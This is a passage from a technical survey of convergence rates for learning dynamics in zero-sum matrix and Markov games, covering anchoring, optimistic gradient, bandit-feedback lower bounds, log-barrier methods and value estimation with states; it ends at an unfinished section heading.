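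Until 2026, it was not known whether anchoring alone could reach a rate of 1/√t in general. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Surina, Suggala and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for problems without limits on the strategies. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof on its own and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) then extended the result to problems with limits, including matrix games, where probabilities cannot be negative.

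Anchoring works better with optimism because optimism already controls the spiral, so the steps no longer have to shrink. If the step factor stays at 0.2 and the pull is about 1/t, the compromise lies at about 5/t of the starting distance, or 0.05% after 10,000 rounds. Cai and Zheng credit Yoon and Ryu with the first proof of a 1/T rate for a method that combines the two, and with a proof that no method can do better across the class of problems they study. Matrix games are a special case, and *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) says the best attainable rate for them is still not fully understood.

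### Comparing the rates

In matching pennies, anchoring slows convergence. Without it, optimistic gradient reduces the distance to equilibrium by a factor of about 10⁹² in 10,000 rounds. Its general guarantee is still only 1/√T, because the same step size has to work in games with small stakes.

Suppose the players compete for c pennies instead of one. The gap at any given strategies is c times as large, but optimistic gradient now reduces the distance by only about 2c² per cent a round. After 10,000 rounds, play has converged if c is close to 1 but has hardly moved if c is 0.001, though little is then at stake. The gap after T rounds is largest for stakes in between, at about c = 5/√T, where it is proportional to 1/√T. Adding anchoring makes the distance proportional to 1/c when the stakes are small. This cancels the c in the gap, so the gap falls like 1/T whatever the stakes.

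| Rule | Rate common to all games of a given size | Rate that depends on the game |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic gradient | 1/√T | Linear |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | None | Linear, if the equilibrium is unique |
| Anchored gradient | 1/√T | |
| Anchoring with optimism | 1/T | |

A2L also has a common rate of 1/T, but it plays averages. Among the rules that don't, optimistic gradient usually converges much sooner, while anchoring with optimism gives a better guarantee for an unknown game.

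### Noisy payoffs

If a player sees every action's payoff with some random error, optimism becomes less reliable, because a forecast from the last two payoffs includes the errors in both. Anchoring works better because the pull toward the anchor gradually erases the effect of old errors.

The steps do have to shrink faster than with exact payoffs. Suppose the step size in round t is of order t^(−s) and the pull is of order 1/t. The pull erases errors over about t rounds, so the remaining errors add up to about √t × t^(−s). The pull and the rotation balance at a distance of about t^(s−1) from equilibrium. With s = 1/2, the choice for exact payoffs, the errors never fade. Smaller steps reduce the errors but strengthen the pull relative to the rotation, which increases this distance. The errors and the distance are of the same order at s = 3/4, where both shrink like t^(−1/4).

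*Improving the Last-Iterate Guarantees of Anytime Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Kim and Alacaoglu, 2026) proves this t^(−1/4) rate for the gap at every round, using one noisy observation per round. Two other papers from 2026 had reached T^(−1/4) only for players who know the final round, and t^(−1/5) otherwise. In 2025, the best rate was about T^(−1/7), which also required knowing the final round. At t^(−1/4), halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times for optimistic gradient with exact payoffs.

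The proof bounds the distance between the noisy strategies and those the same rule would produce without noise, then uses the known convergence of the noiseless ones. The same analysis gives each player a regret of order T^(3/4), which is worse than the usual √T, but its average per round still goes to zero. In an experiment on matrix games with 50 actions per player, the rule did about as well as earlier methods or slightly better.

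Kim and Alacaoglu also reach t^(−1/2) by evaluating the current and previous strategies under the same random error, so most of the error cancels in the difference. A computer can do this when it solves a known game by sampling rows and columns, but players in a repeated game cannot, because they would have to replay an earlier strategy under the current round's random error.

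## The cost of independence when players see only their own payoffs

Under bandit feedback, a player sees only one noisy payoff per round, for the action it took. This is enough for the players' average strategies to approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2). Until 2025, nobody had ruled out the same rate for the strategies played in each round, though the best proven rate was much slower, at t^(−1/8). Cai and colleagues (2023), who proved the slower rate, thought t^(−1/2) might be impossible, partly because Muthukumar and colleagues had already found a conflict between low regret and convergence. Fiegel and colleagues (2025) then proved that the strategies played in each round cannot converge faster than t^(−1/4), or t^(−1/3) if only the expected gap from equilibrium matters.

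### Games that look the same at equilibrium

In the noisy version of matching pennies, player 1 wins a prize with probability 2/3 when the coins match and 1/3 when they differ. The hard games change player 1's chances slightly when it shows heads. With the actions relabelled to fit this example, its chances of winning are:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
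| Player 1 shows tails | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Here ε is a fixed number between −1/12 and 1/12 that the players do not know. Player 2's only equilibrium strategy is to choose each side with probability 1/2, whatever ε is. Player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on ε. Player 1 shows heads with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 58.8% for ε = 0.05 and 43.5% for ε = −0.05.

If player 1 does not know the sign of ε, it has no strategy that is good in both games. Showing heads at most half the time leaves a duality gap of at least 0.025 when ε = 0.05, and showing heads at least half the time leaves a gap of at least 0.025 when ε = −0.05. In general, the gap is at least |ε|/2.

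Now suppose player 2 shows heads with probability 1/2 + b. Player 1's chance of winning is

1/2 + b/3 − 2bε if it shows heads,

1/2 − b/3 if it shows tails.

When b = 0, both chances are 1/2 whatever the value of ε, so player 1 cannot learn which game it is in, however many rounds it plays. It can learn about ε only when player 2 departs from equilibrium, and a convergent rule has to make those departures shrink.

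The size of b determines how many rounds player 1 needs to tell the games ε and −ε apart. Its chance of winning with heads differs by 4bε between the two games, and telling apart two coins whose chances of landing heads differ by D takes on the order of 1/D² tosses. For ε = 0.01, player 1 needs about 2,500 rounds if player 2 always shows heads, but about 6 million if player 2 shows heads 51% of the time.

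### Deriving the exponent

Each round in which player 1 shows heads therefore supplies information in proportion to (bε)², and player 1 needs a total of about 1 to learn the sign of ε. Suppose a rule guarantees a gap of at most t^(−c) in every round t. When ε = 0, the gap is at least a third of player 2's deviation, so b can be at most 3t^(−c). Leaving out constants, the information that player 1 gathers by round T is at most

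ε² × (1 + 2^(−2c) + … + T^(−2c)) ≈ ε² × T^(1 − 2c).

If ε is smaller than T^(c − 1/2), this total is below 1. Player 1 then has a substantial chance of being on the wrong side of one half in round T, which leaves a gap of order T^(c − 1/2). But the rule promised a gap of at most T^(−c), so

c − 1/2 ≤ −c, which means c ≤ 1/4.

If a rule guaranteed c = 1/3, the players would have to be within about 0.002 of equilibrium by round 100 million. But by then their play would have carried too little information to detect any ε below about 0.046.

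The full proof uses the game with ε = 0 as a reference. In round T of that game, player 1 has at least an even chance of favouring heads or at least an even chance of favouring tails (a strategy of exactly one half counts as favouring both). Favouring that side is wrong in one of two altered games, where ε is T^(−1/4)/59 or its negative. Convergence keeps player 2 so close to a fair coin that player 1's observations in that altered game look almost the same as in the reference game. So when T is large, player 1 makes the wrong choice in round T of the altered game with probability at least about a quarter. No rule can therefore keep the root-mean-square gap below t^(−1/4)/236 in all these games, even if the bound only has to hold from some late round on.

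The altered games depend on T, so the theorem restricts only convergence rates guaranteed for all games at once. It does not bound how fast play eventually converges in any single game. Hait and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ito and colleagues that converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in games whose only equilibrium is pure, though the constant can be arbitrarily large. The constant in the lower bound is very small. After 100 million rounds, t^(−1/4)/236 is about 0.00004.

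The proof assumes that not even player 2 sees the actions it draws, and the bound probably depends on this assumption. Suppose player 1 shows heads half the time. It then wins with probability 1/2 − ε/2 when player 2 shows heads and 1/2 + ε/2 when player 2 shows tails. If player 2 sees its own actions, it can estimate ε at the usual t^(−1/2) rate. Player 2 has no use for the estimate, but it could send it to player 1 in code. Sending a bit through deviations of size b takes about 1/b² rounds, so deviations much smaller than t^(−1/4) would be enough. Two players with an agreed code could therefore probably beat the bound in these games, so the theorem is best understood as a limit on players who do not signal.

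### Why expectation allows 1/3 and averages reach 1/2

A bound on the expected gap still allows another plan, in which player 2 tosses a fair coin in most rounds and occasionally shows heads for certain. The information player 1 gains grows with the square of the deviation b, so a deviation of 1/2 in one round out of 100 gives player 1 a hundred times as much information as a deviation of 0.005 in every round, although the average deviation is the same.

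Suppose that in round t, with probability t^(−c), player 2 plays heads for certain. The expected gap is then of order t^(−c), and the information player 1 has gathered by round T is ε² × T^(1 − c), up to constants. The smallest ε player 1 can detect is therefore about T^(−(1 − c)/2). The guarantee requires this to be no larger than T^(−c), so c ≤ 1/3.

Fiegel and colleagues prove that no other plan improves on this. In their bound on the average of the gap raised to the power p, the exponent is 1/(2 + p) for p between 0 and 2 and stays at 1/4 for larger p. The exponent is therefore 1/3 for the expected gap (p = 1) and 1/4 for the root-mean-square gap (p = 2).

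If only the average strategies have to converge, player 2 can show either side with certainty in each round, as long as the two sides balance out in the long run. Information then accumulates as ε² × T, so player 1 can detect an ε of order T^(−1/2).

### Cai and colleagues' entropy method

The matrix-game algorithm of Cai and colleagues (2023) was the first with a proven last-iterate rate under bandit feedback. Each player works with losses between 0 and 1, which it wants to keep small. In round t, a player with d actions does the following:

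1. It draws an action from its current strategy and sees the loss.
2. It estimates the loss of that action as the observed loss divided by x + β, where x is the action's probability. The estimate for every other action is zero.
3. It adds τ ln x to each action's estimate, using that action's own probability.
4. It updates its strategy by multiplicative weights with step size η, keeping every probability at or above 1/(dt²).

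The settings are η = t^(−5/8), β = t^(−3/8) and τ = t^(−1/8). In round 256 they are 1/32, 1/8 and 1/2.

The division in step 2 makes up for the rounds in which the player did not try the action. An action with probability 1/2 and a loss of 1 would get an estimate of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. Without β, an action with probability 0.001 would occasionally get an estimate of 1,000. In round 256, β caps the estimates at 8, but it also biases them downward, so the action with probability 1/2 has an average estimate of 0.8 instead of 1.

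Step 3 is another form of the entropy bonus. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so rare actions look better than they are. In round 256, step 3 subtracts 2.3 from the estimated loss of an action with probability 1%, which is more than any real loss could be. By round 100 million, it subtracts less than 0.5. The floor in step 4 limits how negative these logarithms can get. With two actions, the floor is below 0.00001 by round 256, so it hardly affects play directly.

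The three exponents come from a balance. The proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the players' strategies and the equilibrium of the regularised game. Three errors feed this divergence, and up to logarithms they have the following sizes:

- The bias from β contributes β/τ = t^(−1/4).
- Random error in the estimates contributes η/β = t^(−1/4).
- The regularised equilibrium moves as τ shrinks, which adds about 1/t per round. The entropy term removes a share ητ = t^(−3/4) of the divergence each round, so about t^(−1/4) remains.

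The divergence is therefore of order t^(−1/4), but the gap shrinks only as its square root, t^(−1/8). Regularisation adds an error of about τ, which is also t^(−1/8). Changing any one exponent would increase this error or at least one of the three others. The t^(−1/8) bound holds with high probability in all rounds, while a bound that holds only in expectation improves the rate to t^(−1/6).

### A2L with blocks of sampling

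In the A2L method of Cai and colleagues (2025), players use the running averages of hidden strategies and recover the hidden payoffs by subtraction. Under bandit feedback they have to estimate the payoffs first, so they hold their strategies fixed for blocks of about t⁴ rounds. A player estimates each action's payoff by averaging the payoffs it received when it took that action.

In block t, each player mixes uniformly random play into its strategy with weight 1/t, so that every action comes up. Each action then appears at least about t³ times, so the averages are off by about t^(−3/2). The subtraction multiplies this error by t, making it about t^(−1/2).

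The sum of these errors over n blocks is about 2√n, which is too large. But the regret bound of optimistic multiplicative weights subtracts a term that grows as the strategies move. Cai and colleagues use this term to offset most of the errors' effect, so that only their squares count. The squares add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about ln n, so the gap after n blocks is about 1/n, up to logarithms. Since n blocks last about n⁵/5 rounds, the rate is t^(−1/5). An analysis that adds up the errors instead of their squares gives only t^(−1/7).

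This method updates rarely. With two actions per player and the chance of failure set to 1%, each hidden algorithm updates ten times in the first ten blocks, which take about 233,000 rounds. But the long blocks make the proof more tolerant of errors. When Cai and colleagues considered the same estimates with an accelerated form of optimistic gradient, they could not prove a rate faster than t^(−1/8), because the proof for that algorithm requires progress in every step.

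### Two algorithms that match the bound, with conditions

Fiegel and colleagues (2025) used the method described earlier, in which a shared random number determines when both players explore and when they exploit, to show that their lower bound is tight. The method uses occasional large deviations. While exploring, the players run a standard no-regret algorithm for bandit feedback, and while exploiting, they play that algorithm's average strategies.

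To keep the expected gap small, the players explore in round t with probability t^(−1/3). By round one million, they explore with probability 1% and have done so about 15,000 times. Ignoring constants, the averages from those exploring rounds have a gap of about 0.008, and the chance of exploring adds about 0.01 to the expected gap. Exploring with probability t^(−1/2) instead gives a root-mean-square gap of order t^(−1/4).

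Fiegel and colleagues admit that the method has little practical use, since the exploiting rounds serve only to satisfy the definition of convergence.

Their other algorithm avoids both averages and shared numbers, but the players must know the final round T. Before each round, a player moves its strategy a little towards equal probabilities. The player then draws an action and applies multiplicative weights, dividing the loss by x alone, so the estimates are unbiased and the error from β disappears. The divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls like 1/(τ²t), compared with 1/(τ√t) in earlier work. Taking the square root and adding the regularisation error gives a gap of about 1/(τ√T) + τ in the final round, which is smallest when τ is of order T^(−1/4).

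With two actions per player and T = 100 million rounds, the theorem guarantees a root-mean-square gap of at most 0.071, while the lower bound is 0.00004. Fiegel and colleagues' two bounds have the same exponent in T, but their constants make the upper bound about 1,700 times the lower one.

Fiegel and colleagues tried letting τ shrink like t^(−1/4) during play, so that no final round is necessary, but could not prove convergence. When a player's equilibrium strategy gives some action zero probability, the regularised equilibrium can approach the true one too slowly as τ shrinks. Fiegel and colleagues did prove convergence for a version in which the players gradually move from an old run of the algorithm to a new one with a longer horizon, but the players again need a shared random number to switch together.

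### The log-barrier method

The 2026 algorithm of Fiegel and colleagues needs neither a shared number nor a final round. It replaces entropy with the log-barrier, the sum of −ln x over a player's actions, which rises to infinity as any probability approaches zero. The update is simplest in terms of reciprocals. For each action,

new 1/x = (1 − ητ)/x + η × (estimated loss) + a constant.

The constant is the same for all of a player's actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The estimated loss is again the observed loss divided by x for the action taken, and zero for the others.

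The log-barrier's advantage over entropy appears when a player draws a rare action. Suppose an action with probability 0.001 suffers a loss of 1, so its estimated loss is 1,000, and the step size is 0.01. Multiplicative weights multiplies the action's weight by e^(−10), which cuts its probability to about 0.00000005, so a single unlucky draw practically removes the action. Under the log-barrier, ignoring the small regularisation term and the common constant, 1/x rises from 1,000 to 1,010, and the probability falls only to 0.00099. Each log-barrier step changes a probability by a small share of itself, however rare the action. Entropy controls the size of the steps only on average, which is why the 2025 bounds hold in expectation or root mean square.

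Fiegel and colleagues also change the analysis, tracking the size of the players' remaining incentive to move in the regularised game rather than the distance to a moving equilibrium. The step size η shrinks like t^(−3/4) and τ like t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, so their product is about 1/t. In each round, regularisation reduces the square of this incentive by a fraction of about 1/t, while random error adds about η² = t^(−3/2). Over t rounds the additions come to about t^(−1/2), so the incentive itself is of order t^(−1/4), the same as the regularisation error.

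The resulting bound holds with high probability in every round, though the player must choose the chance of failure in advance. It answers a question that the 2025 paper left open. Fiegel and colleagues do not work out the constants, which they expect to be large in theory but conjecture to be reasonable in practice. The method also achieves the same rate in games like poker, where players take several actions in turn without seeing the full state of the game.

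### Convex strategy sets

In some games a strategy is a point in a continuous set, such as a price or a division of resources, rather than a list of probabilities. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a t^(−1/4) convergence rate with high probability for such games when the payoff is linear in each player's choice and the strategy sets are convex and bounded. The best earlier rate for this setting was t^(−1/6), and it held only in expectation.

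Their players see the expected payoff of the mixed strategies being played. In matching pennies at a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, player 1 would see 0.08, whereas with ordinary bandit feedback it would see a win or a loss of one penny.

The method builds on A2L. In half the rounds of phase t, on average, a player uses its running average, and in the other half it mixes in a share 1/t² of a randomly chosen test strategy. Subtracting the payoff without the test strategy from the payoff with it, then dividing by the share, gives an estimate of what the test strategy would earn. The only noise comes from the opponent's experiments, which are equally small, so it stays moderate even after the division. The players therefore need only about t³ rounds per phase, compared with t⁴ for A2L with sampled actions. The first n phases take about n⁴/4 rounds and leave a gap of about 1/n, so the gap after T rounds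 is on the order of T^(−1/4).

This exponent equals the one in the lower bound, apparently by coincidence. In the hard games, a player who saw the exact payoffs for heads and for tails against the same b could work out both b and ε, unless b were zero. Maiti and colleagues warn that results for the two kinds of feedback are not directly comparable.

### Seeing the opponent's actions

If player 1 in the hard games also sees player 2's actions, it can tally its results against heads and tails separately. When player 1 plays heads, it wins with probability 2/3 − ε against heads and 1/3 + ε against tails, so it can estimate ε even when player 2 tosses a fair coin. The conflict between convergence and learning then disappears in these games.

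Reaching t^(−1/2) in all games is still difficult, because good play may avoid some of the pairs of actions that the players need to learn about. Hait and colleagues show that the players get only t^(−1/4) if they simply estimate the payoff table, compute an equilibrium, and mix in a share r of uniformly random play. A pair that neither player would otherwise use comes up in a share of rounds proportional to r², so its estimated payoff is off by about 1/(r√t). The random play adds a gap of about r. These two errors are equal at r = t^(−1/4), where each is about t^(−1/4).

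The players also cannot simply drop bad actions, as a single learner could. Consider a game with three actions, where A beats B by 1, B beats C by a small unknown amount s, and A ties with C. If both players choose C, each could gain s by switching to B, so the gap is 2s. The players can learn s only by playing B against C, which has a gap of more than 1 because B loses to A. They therefore have to keep playing a pair with a large gap to find out how small the gap is when both choose C.

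Hait and colleagues solve this with a log-barrier. The players recompute their strategies only when the number of rounds has doubled, about 20 times in the first million rounds. Each time, they solve the estimated game with a log-barrier of strength g, which shrinks like t^(−1/2). They then play an action that looks worse than the current strategy by D with probability roughly g/D. At g = 0.001, they play an action that is worse by 0.5 about 0.2% of the time, which lowers their expected payoff by about 0.001 per round. A worse action would lower it no more, because they would play it less often. The gap is of order d²/√t with high probability in every round, where d is the number of actions per player.

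*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves this to √(d/t), apart from logarithms. No method can do better, because even if all of player 2's actions are identical, player 1 still has to find the best of d actions by trial. With 100 actions per player, the new bound is 1,000 times smaller. Like A2L, the method plays averages. It runs in phases and halves its target for the gap from one phase to the next. Each phase starts from the result of the last and mixes in new learning slowly enough that the gap never rises above 5/4 of the phase's starting bound. A player stores only a few lists of d numbers, not the payoff table.

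Hait and colleagues also compared their algorithm with the simple approach and with four algorithms that ignore the opponent's actions, including the 2023 entropy method, A2L with blocks and the log-barrier method. They used two security games, with 61 × 21 and 39 × 35 actions, and ran each for ten million rounds. Their algorithm had the smallest gap throughout, and most of the measured rates were close to the theoretical ones.

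### Which part of independence is expensive

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

| Method | What a player sees besides its own actions | What the bound covers | Rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of no-regret play | Own payoffs | Average strategies | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Entropy method (2023) | Own payoffs | Every round, high probability | t^(−1/8) | 10¹⁶ |
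| Entropy method, other settings | Own payoffs | Every round, in expectation | t^(−1/6) | 10¹² |
| A2L with blocks | Own payoffs | Every round, high probability | t^(−1/5) | 10¹⁰ |
| Exploring together | Own payoffs and a shared random number | Every round, in expectation | t^(−1/3) | 10⁶ |
| Regularisation for a known T | Own payoffs | Final round, root mean square | T^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Log-barrier (2026) | Own payoffs | Every round, high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
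| Convex strategy sets | Payoffs of the strategies themselves | Every round, high probability | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Observed actions | Own payoffs and the opponent's actions | Every round, high probability | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |

The number of actions can change how the methods rank. Zhang worked out from the log-barrier proof that the method's bound grows like d², so the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given gap grows like d⁸. For ten actions and a gap of 0.01, the guarantee requires 10¹⁶ rounds, compared with 10¹¹ for A2L with blocks and 10⁵ for Zhang's own method. Actual play may be much faster than these guarantees, but the log-barrier method has a better guarantee than A2L only for extremely small gaps.

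Banning messages and shared random numbers does little to slow convergence. The lower bound applies even to players who share a random number, and the log-barrier method reaches t^(−1/4) without one. Players who see each other's actions reach t^(−1/2) without messages, shared randomness or advance knowledge of the payoff table, so not knowing the game does not explain the slower rate. The restriction that slows players is being unable to see the opponent's actions, and it slows them only when their current strategies have to converge.

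Seeing the opponent's actions also helps with a different goal. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) studies how far a learner's total payoff falls short of the value of the game against an arbitrary opponent. If the learner sees the opponent's actions, the shortfall after T rounds can stay within a constant times (log T)², where the constant depends on the game. Ito and colleagues showed that if the learner doesn't see them, the shortfall grows at least as fast as √T in some games with two actions per player. After 100 million rounds, (log T)² is about 340 and √T is 10,000.

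Methods that use the opponent's actions count as uncoupled under Hart and Mas-Colell's definition but not under the bandit definition. Hait and colleagues give examples of players who see each other's actions, such as companies that observe their competitors' prices. But observing actions makes the players less separate than they look. In Zhang's last-iterate method, both players see the same actions and payoffs, and each uses them to compute both players' strategies, so in effect each runs the same central calculation.

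## Games with states: learning while future values change

A matrix game has one payoff table, while a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, has several states, each with its own table. The players' actions determine both the current payoff and the probability of each possible next state, so an action with a low immediate payoff can still be worth taking if it makes a better state more likely.

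### The value of a state

Most convergence results concern discounted games, where a payoff counts for less the later it comes. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a state under a pair of policies is player 1's expected total payoff from there on:

V = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₖ is the payoff k rounds later. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. Every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary policies, and each state has the same value in all equilibria. The duality gap at a state is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching policies when play starts there. The gap of the whole game is the largest of these.

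Suppose a game has two states, Start and Bonus, and γ = 0.8. At Start the players play matching pennies. If both show heads, they spend the next round in Bonus, where player 2 pays 1.45 pennies to player 1 whatever they do, and then return to Start. After any other outcome they stay at Start.

At equilibrium, Start is worth 1 penny to player 1 and Bonus is worth 2.25. Adding 0.8 times the value of the next state to each payoff turns Start into an ordinary matrix game, its local game:

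| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 2.8 | −1 + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1 + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 | 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |

In equilibrium both players show heads 40% of the time, and the local game has a value of 1, which matches the value of Start used in the table. This check works in any discounted game, because a set of values is correct exactly when each state's value equals the value of its local game. Someone who knows the whole game can therefore guess the values, solve every local game, use the results as the next guesses, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

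If both players flip fair coins, which is the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies, the gap here is 2.07. Player 2 could hold the value of Start to 0 by always showing tails, and player 1 could raise it to 2.07 by always showing heads.

### A payoff table that moves

Learners do not know that Start is worth 1 and Bonus 2.25, so they have to estimate these values while they learn to play. Their estimates change the local game. If the players think Bonus is worth D more than Start, the equilibrium of the local game at Start is to show heads with probability 2/(4 + 0.8D). That is 50% when D = 0, 45% when D = 0.5 and 40% at the correct value, D = 1.25. The estimates also depend on how the players behave. For example, while both toss fair coins, Start yields 1.21 instead of 1. Each player therefore faces a changing opponent, as in a matrix game, and also a changing payoff table.

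In a game with a fixed last round, that round is an ordinary matrix game, so the players can learn it first. Once its value settles, the payoff table for the round before is fixed, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Wei and colleagues note that convergence proofs for such games can go layer by layer. In a discounted game, the values of Start and Bonus depend on each other, so neither settles first.

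Averaging policies also becomes unreliable. If the players show heads at Start with probabilities p and q, the value of Start is

V = [(2p − 1)(2q − 1) + 1.16pq] / (0.2 + 0.16pq).

If player 2 always shows heads, showing heads every round is worth 6 to player 1 and showing tails every round is worth −5. Tossing a fair coin each round is worth 2.07, which is more than the midpoint of 0.5 because player 1's policy also changes how often the players reach Bonus. The link between low regret and the gap of the average strategies relied on linear payoffs, so it does not carry over to whole policies.

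This formula has the form of John von Neumann's 1945 ratio game. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) uses ratio games as a test case. Proofs that optimistic methods converge usually require that a gradient step never points away from the equilibrium. The paper gives ratio games with two actions per player that violate this condition. In its experiments, a close relative of optimistic gradient still converged, though it oscillated in one game. The paper leaves proving convergence as an open problem.

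### One slow player, or slow value estimates

Daskalakis and colleagues instead made the players learn at very different speeds. Each player treats its opponent as part of the environment and, after each episode, adjusts its policy in the direction that seems to raise its own payoff. To reach an accuracy of ε, the slow player uses steps proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player uses steps proportional to ε^6. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the fast player's steps are about 30,000 times as large. The fast player therefore stays close to a best response, and the slow player in effect learns to do well against an opponent that always responds optimally.

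This was the first convergence rate for independent policy gradient in general zero-sum Markov games, but it covers only the average quality of the slow player's policies over the run. Anne Condon found a similar asymmetry in 1990, in games where only one player chooses at each state. Play can cycle if both players keep switching to best responses, or if both improve their policies step by step, but it converges if one player switches to best responses while the other improves step by step.

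In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, by Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), each player learns at two speeds. It quickly updates its estimates of what each action is worth in each state, and slowly updates its estimates of what the states themselves are worth. The game in each state therefore changes little while the players learn it. Each player uses a smoothed best response, which favours the actions with the highest estimates but gives every action some probability, with a temperature parameter controlling the smoothing. Both players use the same rule, see only their own payoffs and the state, and need not know that the game is zero-sum.

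The value estimates converge with probability 1, and so do weighted averages of the smoothed best responses at each state. Averaging works because payoffs in a local game are linear once the values have settled. The theorem does not show that the policies in use converge, and it gives no rate. Exact convergence also requires the temperature to fall extremely slowly. With the settings of one simulation, the temperature drops only from 0.07 to about 0.066 over the first million visits to a state.

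If the average of the smoothed best responses converges, the players could play that average. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rule of this kind, in which each player moves its policy a small step towards its current smoothed best response. An inner loop learns the local games with the values held fixed, and an outer loop then updates the values. Because each player keeps its own value estimates, the two players' payoffs in a local game are not exact negatives of each other during learning, and the proof has to account for the discrepancy.

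Smoothing alone provides too little exploration. With two actions, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the proven lower bound on each action's probability is only about 2 in a billion. The number of rounds needed to approach an equilibrium then grows exponentially as the target gap shrinks. Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding deliberate exploration, which gives an expected gap of order t^(−1/8) at the end of a run.

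### Keeping every state in play

These methods also require the players to keep visiting every state. The usual condition is the hitting-time assumption: under every pair of stationary policies, the expected time to reach any state from any other is at most some number L. The Start and Bonus game violates it. Equilibrium play reaches Bonus after 16% of the rounds at Start, but a player 2 who always shows tails would keep the players out of Bonus forever. If all the other outcomes at Start also led to Bonus with probability 10%, the assumption would hold with L = 10. Sayin and colleagues' weaker theorem requires only that some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other, so it guarantees play near equilibrium, in the averaged sense, even in the original game. Chen and colleagues' proof requires the hitting-time assumption and also excludes games that can fall into a fixed rotation.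 Start and Bonus alternate in this way if both players always show heads.

Wei and colleagues used the hitting-time assumption to prove that both players' final policies converge. Each player runs optimistic gradient separately at each state, while a critic estimates the values. In a matrix game, the progress from optimism outweighs the errors caused by the strategies' own movement. With states, the payoff table also changes, which adds two more errors, one from its change since the last update and one from its remaining distance to the equilibrium table. The critic keeps both small by updating the values more slowly over time. With γ = 0.8, it moves a value 10% of the way towards the latest estimate at update 100, but only 0.1% of the way at update 10,000.

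The resulting gap is of order t^(−1/8), with a constant that depends on the game. The method also needs the coordinated batches of rounds described earlier, and the players have to know L to set the batch length.

Nash-V, a 2020 algorithm by Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu, needs no such assumption because it explores. After training, the players can extract a nearly optimal policy, but its actions depend on more than the current state, and storing it takes space proportional to the length of training. Nobody has shown that the policies the players use during training converge.

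### The entropy method with states

Cai and colleagues (2023) removed the batches and the need to know L. Each player runs their entropy method separately at every state, counting an action's payoff as the immediate payoff plus the discounted value estimate of the next state. After each visit to a state, the player moves its value estimate for that state a little towards this sum.

The rate is slightly worse than in matrix games because the value estimates must also move slowly. Suppose the regularisation τ shrinks like n^(−k) over n visits to a state. As in the matrix game, the step size η then shrinks like n^(−5k) and the gap like n^(−k). A value step of size α can shift the regularised equilibrium by about α/τ, and the players correct only a share ητ of their error per visit. The remaining error is therefore about α/(ητ²), which must be as small as n^(−2k), so α must shrink like n^(−9k).

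However, α cannot shrink as fast as 1/n. With α = 1/n, an error in the values would fade only like n^(−(1−γ)), or n^(−0.01) for γ = 0.99. So 9k has to stay below 1, and the rate is t^(−1/(9 + ν)) for any fixed ν above zero. A smaller ν brings the rate closer to t^(−1/9), but it also increases the factor L^(2 + 1/ν) in the bound. If L = 10, this factor is 1,000 for ν = 1 and a trillion for ν = 0.1.

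### Path convergence

Without the hitting-time assumption, some states may be almost impossible to reach under any policies, so requiring good play in every state is unreasonable. Cai and colleagues therefore introduced a weaker standard called path convergence. Each round is evaluated using the matrix game at the players' current state, with future values set to their equilibrium values. The duality gap of the players' current strategies is computed in this game, and path convergence requires the average of these gaps over all rounds so far to go to zero.

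The algorithm for this setting adds an exploration bonus, as Nash-V does, which makes a player overvalue states it has rarely visited. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap exceeds a chosen level u in at most 1/u⁹ rounds. If u = T^(−1/10), the gap exceeds u in at most T^(9/10) of the T rounds, so the average gap is of order T^(−1/10). Over 10 billion rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap exceeds 0.1 in at most a tenth of them.

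Path convergence assumes that both players will play at equilibrium from the next round on, but they may not. Suppose γ = 0.8 and player 2 can stay in a quiet state for free or pay 0.1 pennies to move both players into one round of matching pennies, after which they return. Matching pennies is worth nothing at equilibrium, so player 2 stays, and the path gap is zero in every round. But if player 1's untested policy in matching pennies is to show heads every time, player 2 could repeatedly pay 0.1 and win a penny. That plan is worth 1.94 to player 2, so the true duality gap is large.

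Path convergence still has practical value. If a new episode starts with probability 1 − γ after each round, it implies that both players' long-run average payoffs match the value of the game. It also rules out the endless cycling of ordinary no-regret rules in the states the players keep visiting. For a stronger guarantee, Cai and colleagues suggest measuring the true gap from the starting states at the beginning of each episode. In 2023 they knew of no proof that any algorithm makes this gap converge to zero without assumptions about how states follow each other, even with a single player.

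### Zhang's algorithm step by step

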